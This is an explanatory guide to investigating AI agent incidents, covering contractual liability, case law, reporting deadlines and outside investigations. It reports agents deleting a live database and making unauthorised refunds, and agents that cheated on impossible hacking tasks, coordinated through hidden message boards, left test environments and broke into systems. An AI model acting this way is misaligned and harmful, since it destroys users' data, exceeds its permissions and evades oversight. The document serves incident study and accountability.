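| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Older terms: indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |

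An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability. For example, both companies will defend a customer if a third party claims that the service infringed its copyright. Neither indemnity would cover a claim against PocketOS by a car rental firm that lost its bookings.

Suppose the refund agent had come from a vendor whose contract capped its liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, and the retailer had paid $60,000 in that time. If all 412 refunds that night had been wrong and nobody had returned the money, the loss would have been $181,280. The retailer could have recovered at most $60,000 from the vendor, so it would have lost at least $121,280. If it had been a customer for only two months at the same rate, the cap would have been $10,000.

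The double payments came to $6,160, well under the cap. To recover that from the vendor, the retailer would still have to show that the vendor broke a promise or a legal duty, and an "as is" contract contains few promises. The retailer would do better to ask the 14 customers to return the second payment, since the law generally lets a payer recover money paid by mistake.

If Cursor gave PocketOS a warranty like the one in OpenAI's older terms, the statements in Cursor's documentation about guardrails against destructive actions might be part of what it promised. Without such a warranty, Cursor could argue that those statements were only marketing. Vendors often rewrite their documentation, so the investigator should save the version from the day of the incident.

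Caps also have legal limits. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe, and section 1668 of the state's Civil Code prevents a company from contracting out of liability for fraud or wilful injury. In 2025 the California Supreme Court held that this also bars a contract from capping damages for wilful injury. Courts usually uphold a cap on damages for ordinary negligence in a contract between businesses. PocketOS may have no contract with Anthropic, because it used Claude through Cursor. If so, Anthropic's cap might not bind PocketOS, but PocketOS also couldn't sue Anthropic for breach of contract.

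### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An outsider who suffers a loss usually sues the company they dealt with. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount after booking, which contradicted another page on the site. Air Canada refused to pay and in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

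In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the other page, because the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its site more than another. The airline had to pay $812.02 in damages and fees, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

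The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada is good support for the view that a deployer can't blame its own software when a customer complains. It is much less helpful on agents, because the chatbot gave information but took no actions. McCarthy Tétrault's article *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) points out that the airline gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot and doesn't seem to have relied on any disclaimer. A company that could prove it had tested its software carefully might therefore do better. The tribunal did not have to divide the loss between the airline and a vendor, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

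Moffatt was also a customer of the airline. US, Canadian and English courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss from negligence when the parties had no close relationship. A traveller who missed a holiday because a rental firm lost her booking would probably struggle to win a negligence claim against Cursor or Railway.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a vendor's liability to people who never chose its product. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its recruitment software and got none of them. One rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

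In law, an agent is a person or company authorized to act for another. US discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional tasks to it, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether a person or a program carries out the task.

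Judge Lin gave the example of a vendor that designs a tool to reject graduates of historically black colleges without telling the employers who use it. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they lacked the intent, so if the vendor were not liable as their agent, nobody would be. She contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to filter out applicants over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

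Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in May 2025 the judge in Mobley v. Workday let the age claim go ahead as a collective that other applicants could join, though Workday could contest this after discovery. In March 2026 she held that the federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants, according to HR Dive. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* concludes that the March order changed little.

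The ruling of 22 June 2026 is more useful to an investigator. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the California claims may proceed and that Workday's liability under state law doesn't depend on its customers' liability. A vendor can therefore be directly liable for its own part in a decision.

Employers remain exposed to liability too. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, notes that the collective excludes applicants screened only by criteria the employer chose. The court also treated Workday's bias tests of one feature as privileged. A deployer may never see the vendor's tests, so it should keep its own, along with a record of its settings.

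No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's filings of 10 November, in which Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the collective action. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The court will hear these arguments on 9 March 2027.

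The rulings interpret discrimination statutes, so they don't decide who pays for a deleted database. But Railway's API resembles the spreadsheet, since it carried out a request it had no part in choosing, while Cursor and Anthropic supplied the software that chose the request. Railway could still be negligent for carrying out such requests without a delay.

### Contracts that an agent agrees to

An agent can also cause a loss by agreeing to a bad deal, such as ordering ten thousand chairs instead of ten. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which applies when the parties have agreed to deal electronically. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the company, which is usually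 hard to deny if the company connected the agent to its purchasing account.

Courts reached similar results long before these statutes. McCarthy Tétrault cites a 1972 case in which a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. The court reasoned that a computer only follows the information and directions its programmers supply. That is a poor description of a language model, but a judge could reach the same result because the company chose to let the model act for it.

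The Uniform Act lets an individual cancel a transaction after making a mistake with somebody else's electronic agent, if the agent gave no chance to correct it and the individual acts promptly. This protects a customer who types the wrong quantity into a shop's system, but not a shop whose own agent makes a mistake. The shop would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps most when the other side knew or should have known that something was wrong.

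In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that automated programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court examined what the programmer knew or expected when he wrote the trading program, and upheld the trades. The program always gave the same output for the same input, so it made sense to examine the programmer's knowledge. With a language model, it isn't clear whose knowledge a court would examine. The investigator should record what the deployer had authorised the agent to buy, what the other party could see of those limits, and when someone first objected.

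### California's AB 316

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which AB 316 added and which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. They may still present evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable, and on the fault of others.

Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow, and the Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence. Business groups feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The committee replied that claimants still have to prove their case and that defendants may rebut it.

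If a rental firm sued PocketOS in California, PocketOS couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had decided on its own to delete the data. It could argue that Railway's lack of a deletion delay contributed to the loss, or that nobody could have foreseen an agent looking for a token in an unrelated file. Each published incident weakens the foreseeability argument. The safeguard table matters more under this law because a defendant will draw its remaining arguments from it.

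### EU product liability and the AI Act

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems supplied over the internet. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by defects, even without proof of negligence. A model vendor can be liable as the maker of a defective component. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

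Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm:

| Loss | Possible claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes a company's customer database | No; the claimant is a company and used the data for work |
| A traveller pays more for another car after her booking disappears | No; the loss is purely financial |
| An agent on a home computer destroys a family's photographs | Yes, for the cost of restoring them |
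| An agent controlling a machine injures an employee | Yes |

A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply with the order, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it malfunctioned obviously in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link was likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

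These rules could help an injured person get an agent's logs in countries without broad discovery. A contract can't exclude or limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so a 12-month cap would be no defence. If two companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can claim all of it from either, and the companies then divide it between themselves. Each country has to write the directive into national law, and the old rules continue to cover products already on the market.

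Most deployers who lose money to an agent will therefore have to rely on their contracts and on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

The AI Act regulates conduct but does not itself give an injured company a right to compensation. For high-risk systems, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and must explain its limits in the instructions. The deployer must follow those instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, can take on the provider's duties too. These duties, like the Act's logging rules, have been postponed, but they are already a sensible guide to what each side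 should do.

### Few precedents, and uncertain insurance

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a decision that divides a loss between a vendor and a deployer after an AI agent deleted data or made a wrong payment. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers, but his data was recovered, which removed much of what PocketOS could have claimed. Amazon's suit against Perplexity, filed in November 2025, concerns whether an agent that shops on users' behalf may enter Amazon's site, not who pays for an agent's mistakes.

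The contracts help explain the lack of detailed rulings on agents. A claim capped at a year's fees may not justify the legal costs. Anthropic's terms also send disputes to arbitration after 45 days of informal talks, and arbitrators' decisions are usually confidential. Job applicants could take Workday to court because they were not its business customers. The first detailed rulings on agents may likewise come from cases brought by people who are not the vendor's customers.

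No published court decision appears to settle how ordinary business insurance covers an agent's mistakes either. A cyber policy may pay only after a security failure or unauthorised access. PocketOS's agent used a valid token, so an insurer could argue that neither occurred. Some policies also cover accidental system failures, which would fit this case better. Crime insurance often requires fraud, and nobody defrauded the retailer when its agent paid 14 customers twice.

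General liability policies mainly cover injury and damage to physical property, and their standard US wording doesn't count electronic data as property. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A few specialist insurers sell cover for AI failures. A company should read the exclusions in its policies and notify every insurer that might be involved, because it can lose cover by giving notice late.

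### Who should bear more of the loss

The best argument for putting more of the loss on vendors is that one repair by a vendor protects all its customers. Railway could add a delay to its API in days, while thousands of customers would each have had to build a substitute. Vendors also learn about failures across many customers, and a deployer can't inspect the model. A vendor that owes at most a year's fees has less financial reason to find and repair dangerous defaults.

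Vendors can also spread the cost of a loss across their customers, while a deployer that bears it alone might go out of business. If one customer in a hundred lost $181,280 each year, covering those losses in full would cost about $1,813 per customer, or 3% of a $60,000 fee.

But customers differ in how much they could lose. If each stood to lose $10 million, the same one-in-a-hundred risk would cost an average of $100,000 per customer, more than the whole fee. The vendor usually doesn't know how much is at stake, what credentials are on the machine, or whether a backup exists, while the deployer knows or can find out. If vendors paid for all losses, careful deployers would subsidise careless ones, and vendors might refuse to sell agents that can do anything useful.

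Both arguments depend on who could have prevented the particular loss at the lowest cost, which varies by safeguard. It makes sense for a vendor to bear more of the loss when a default that customers can't change, or a false statement about a safeguard, caused the harm. A deployer should bear more when it gave the agent access that the task didn't require or kept no separate backup. The usual cap is the same whether the vendor ignored a known bug or the deployer ignored a clear warning. A large deployer can try to negotiate a higher cap for losses from the vendor's own safeguards, but a company the size of PocketOS probably has to accept the standard terms.

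### When an employee approved the action

The last person to touch the system often gets the blame, especially if the log shows that they clicked "approve". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of someone blamed for a system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

An approval was real control only if the employee had a fair chance to recognise the danger and refuse. The evidence is usually in the approval log, the screen design and the company's own instructions:

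| Evidence | Suggests real control | Suggests a formality |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | Displayed the exact command, its target and the likely effect | Asked only whether to allow a tool |
| Time | Long enough to check the request | Seconds per request, because of a quota or queue |
| Past refusals | Staff refused some requests without trouble | Nobody refused, or managers complained about delays |
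| Knowledge | The employee understood the system and could ask for help | The employee had no training or access to the relevant records |

Workload alone can determine whether a reviewer is responsible for a mistake she approved. Suppose she receives 120 refund requests an hour, and checking one properly takes three minutes. She can check only 20 an hour, so the company has designed a process in which five out of six approvals are guesses. It would be unfair to discipline her for one of the 100 she couldn't check, and the company shouldn't tell a court or customer that a person reviewed every refund.

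Accident investigators also ask whether another competent person in the same position would have done the same. A company can test this by showing colleagues the harmful request on the original screen, mixed in with ordinary requests, without telling them what happened. If most of them approve it, replacing the employee who originally approved it won't prevent the next incident. The test has to recreate the time pressure, since people look more carefully at a single request when they aren't rushed.

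Some employees do bear responsibility. An engineer might switch off approval prompts against a clear rule, or copy a production key into an agent's folder after a warning. Even then, the investigator should find out whether managers knew and tolerated it, and whether the approved method was too slow to use. The same questions apply to the manager who set the quota and the executive who ignored a request for narrower permissions. At PocketOS, Crane created the token himself, so there would be no basis for blaming a junior engineer for that choice.

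The law generally makes employers bear the losses from their employees' ordinary mistakes. Employers are normally liable to outsiders for their staff's negligence in the course of their work. California's Labor Code also requires employers to cover losses that employees necessarily incur in doing their jobs. German courts usually spare an employee who was only slightly careless, divide the loss for ordinary negligence, and impose full liability mostly for gross negligence or intent. The *Mobley* order notes an earlier appeals court decision that supervisors are not personally liable under two of the main US discrimination statutes.

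An investigator also has to check whether the employee was sent the requests to approve. After the refund agent read the wrong limit, it stopped passing requests above $500 to staff. The employee who had handled the earlier requests had no chance to stop the later payments, even if the company's process chart still showed a human approving each payment.

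## Reporting the findings and using outside investigators

A company usually has to report an incident long before it has worked out who was responsible for what, and sometimes before it knows what the agent did. The shortest deadlines are only hours long. Which deadlines apply depends on the kind of company and what the agent damaged, and several can apply at once.

### Deadlines

| Rule | Whom it binds | What starts the clock | First deadline | Status in December 2026 |
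|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The company that decides how personal data is used (the controller) | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | In force |
| US securities rule (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | Companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | Four business days | In force since December 2023 |
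| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Mostly medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud services | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Applies through national laws |
| DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware | In force since January 2025 |
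| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems; deployers must tell the provider and the authorities | Finding a likely link between the system and a serious incident | At most 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions | Little effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Learning of a serious incident | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | Enforceable since August 2026 |
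| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Determining that a safety incident occurred | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

A company that only uses an agent is mainly affected by the GDPR, the SEC rule, NIS2 and DORA, because Article 55 and the two state laws apply to the companies that develop the models. California's definition of a critical safety incident also mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it wouldn't cover a deleted database.

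The reporting rules for deployers depend on an incident's effect, regardless of whether a person or an agent caused it. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes accidental loss, so an agent that deletes customer records can cause one even if nobody stole anything. The SEC has also said that an accident can count as a cybersecurity incident. If the rental firms that used PocketOS had been in the EU, they would probably have been the data controllers, and PocketOS would have had to notify them without undue delay. The refund agent's double payments didn't expose data or disable any system, so they probably wouldn't trigger any of these reporting deadlines.

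Suppose an agent at a German bank with a US-listed parent deletes account records at 02:00 on a Monday. Staff notice at 09:00 and classify the incident as major at 15:00. On Wednesday, the parent decides the incident is material. The bank's first DORA notice is due at 19:00 on Monday and its GDPR notice at 09:00 on Thursday. The parent's SEC filing is due the following Tuesday. The bank owes no separate NIS2 notice, because banks report under DORA instead.

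It can be hard to say when a company became aware of an incident. At OpenAI, on-call responders identified the agents' message board eight days before the July response, but the leaders of that response didn't know about it. In a similar case, a regulator could well treat the company as aware from the moment the responders knew. A company also can't safely postpone the SEC deadline by putting off its decision on materiality, because it has to make that decision without unreasonable delay.

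Some of these rules may change. US banking groups asked the SEC in 2025 to withdraw its rule, and in November of that year the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches. The company should check the rules in force on the day it learns of the incident, along with its customer contracts and insurance policies, which may set shorter deadlines.

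### Reporting before the facts are settled

The notification rules let a company report an incident before it has all the facts. It can give a GDPR authority the details in stages. In an SEC filing, it can state that required information is not yet available, and then amend the filing within four business days of obtaining it. The company therefore does not need to guess at missing details, although customers who want to hear that the problem is over will pressure it to.

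These are some sentences that PocketOS might have been tempted to write on the first Saturday, with versions that would have held up better:

| Tempting | Safer |
|---|---|
| The agent destroyed our backups. | The hosting dashboard shows no backups. We have asked Railway whether other copies exist. |
| The agent thought it was deleting test data. | The agent sent a request that deleted a volume holding live data. We have not established why. |
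| Nobody outside the company saw customer data. | We have found no sign of outside access in the logs checked so far. Railway's access logs have not arrived. |
| This was a one-off. | We have reviewed one run and have not yet searched the others. |

A first notice can include an inference if the company labels it as one and cites the record it is based on. The notice should not include claims about what the agent believed. In July, Anthropic claimed that Claude thought its targets were simulated, and the company corrected that claim 41 days later.

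The correction is a decent model because Anthropic said which claim it was withdrawing and what evidence had changed its view. Publishing early was still defensible, since two of the affected organisations might otherwise have waited weeks to learn of the intrusions.

A company should date every version of its notice and send corrections to everyone who received the original. If it silently edits the web page, a customer with a screenshot may reasonably suspect a cover-up.

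### What the final report needs

For the refund agent, a final report might contain:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | All refund runs in the past year; the retailer's other agents are excluded |
| Sources | Payment ledger, tool log, transcript, policy document, interviews, reruns |
| Gaps | The document's edit history has not arrived |
| Timeline | From the first timeout to the customer's call, with the source of each time |
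| Causes and confidence | Double payments: the software gave each retry a new reference number (recorded). Refunds above $500: the wrong limit in the document (inferred, with strong support from reruns) |
| Responsibility | Who controlled the retry software, the document and the agent's payment permissions |
| Remedies | Reuse reference numbers; make the payment software refuse refunds above $500 without approval |
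| Proof | Results of simulated timeouts and oversized requests, with a date for the next check |

Investigators should report gaps in their evidence as carefully as their findings. A reader should be able to tell whether they searched a set of records and found nothing, or never had the records.

Companies often report a remedy without proof that it works. The retailer might only correct the policy document, but the agent still paid the $1,200 refund in 3 of 50 reruns with the correct document. A limit in the payment software is a better remedy and easier to test, because the software follows a fixed rule. A few requests just below and just above $500, with and without approval, would probably reveal a mistake. Testing a new instruction to the agent would take many reruns, and the retailer would have to repeat them whenever the vendor changed the model.

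A company can also test its safeguards against the original incident. When Anthropic did this, it found that the classifiers shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and the classifiers for Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. This evidence is useful, but a safeguard that stops a known attack may still miss the next one. Anthropic concedes that its earlier tests had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

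A company that runs two tracks will have a factual report and a privileged memo from counsel. The factual report can state that the contractor maintained the policy document and that nobody checked the limit. The questions of whether this was negligent and whether to sue belong in the memo.

Regulators' requirements are a reason to write a factual report even when lawyers direct the whole investigation. The final NIS2 report, normally due a month after the 72-hour notice, must describe the likely root cause and the measures taken. If a company's only account of the cause is in a privileged document, it can't easily send that account to an authority and also keep it privileged.

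### Six days at OpenAI

Outside investigators can make a report more credible, but much depends on what the company lets them see and publish. The best-documented example is the investigation of the Hugging Face incident by two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI agreed the terms with them on 29 July 2026. It first offered two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

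The agreement covered seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What were the key actions, in order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did this change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, and the answer was partly favourable to the company. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a published set of hacking exercises. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and METR explains that impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat. The question was still worth asking, because anyone who gives agents tasks needs to know this.

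OpenAI set the period the investigators would cover, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the safeguards were adequate, or how well OpenAI had handled the incident. They couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

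Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Some denied that the result was independent, because OpenAI had chosen the period, could remove material, and could decline to invite the same people next time. Critics compared this unfavourably with air-accident investigation, where a public body has its own powers and decides what to publish.

The investigators acknowledged in their report that they had been aware of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions. But they stood by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They also credited OpenAI with supplying more data when they complained of gaps.

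The critics are right that the report's scope was too narrow, and this is a bigger problem here than the redactions. The report is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but not of whether OpenAI responded well or fixed the cause, because the investigators had agreed not to look at either. A company claims too much if it cites such a review as evidence that nothing is wrong.

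### Anthropic's wider terms

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September, runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic has also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so people without an agreement can check part of its account.

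These terms are clearly better on time and scope, but we don't yet know whether they produce a better investigation. METR appears to have published no report on the four incidents by early December, although the eight weeks ended in early November if they began when Anthropic announced the agreement.

METR has published other work on Anthropic since then, on different terms. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's written risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but requested no redactions. METR had far more access for its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

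METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, although they can't check the withheld evidence. Anthropic's power to redact didn't stop METR from disagreeing with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold.

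A deployer that hires an outside investigator can use parts of both arrangements. The investigator should be able to extend the period under review and add questions if the evidence warrants it, and to publish the terms of the work. If the company needs to remove trade secrets or customers' data, the investigator should be free to say so and to say whether the removal affected the conclusions.

### METR's proposed questions

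The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a much broader investigation that METR proposed before its work at OpenAI began. Under the proposal, AI companies would log incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or review deep investigations of the worst. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at major developers.

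The researchers would be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first one could give the public basic facts sooner.

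An ordinary deployer can answer more of METR's questions than one might expect:

| Question | Could a deployer answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved, and under what conditions? | Mostly, with the vendor's confirmation of the exact version |
| Which safeguards were active? | Its own, yes; for the vendor's filters it has to ask |
| How did the agent's reasoning develop? | Only in part, unless it runs an open-weight model |
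| Did the agent deceive people? | It can show that a statement was false; intent is much harder |
| Did several agents work together? | Yes, if it kept all their records |
| Would the agent have done something worse in other circumstances? | In part, by rerunning it in simulations |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? | No |
| Did the behaviour emerge suddenly in training? | No |
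| Will the planned fixes work? | For its own fixes, yes; for a retrained model it can test only the result |

The deployer is also better placed than the vendor to answer OpenAI's added question, whether the task contributed, because it set the task.

Even the vendor may be unable to answer questions about training. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause. A vendor that says it doesn't know why its model behaved as it did may therefore be answering honestly, but the deployer should still ask what the vendor examined.

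### The European Commission's inquiries

Under the AI Act, the European Commission has been asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, as Euronews first reported on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A few days earlier, a panel of scientific experts that advises the Commission had held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

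The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU. As of 6 December it was still assessing the replies and had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open proceedings in December or January. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

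The main legal obstacle is that the incidents happened during internal tests. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose to gather data, which fits an accidental escape poorly.

The Commission takes a broader view, telling Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may cover models that a company uses only internally. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no consensus and points out that the Act is product legislation,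 built around placing products on the market.

The Commission's view fits the Act's purpose better, since a model can do serious damage before anyone sells it. The companies have a respectable argument from the Act's wording, but their narrower reading may lead to odd results. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR describes as publicly deployed, and nearly all the others ran on the unreleased research model. If Sol was already on the EU market in July, the narrower reading might apply the Act to a small part of one attack and exempt the rest. Anthropic's incidents happened during its regular pre-release tests, so the same reading could exempt all of them.

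The dispute also affects what developers have to report. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required OpenAI to do so, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that a report is missing for an earlier incident, in May, when OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public source of software packages.

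If its reading prevails, the Commission could order the kind of outside investigation that METR had to negotiate. Implementing rules in force since 10 August set out how a developer must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). But those powers are for evaluating models, and an expert who arrives months after an incident will still depend on the transcripts and model versions the developer kept.
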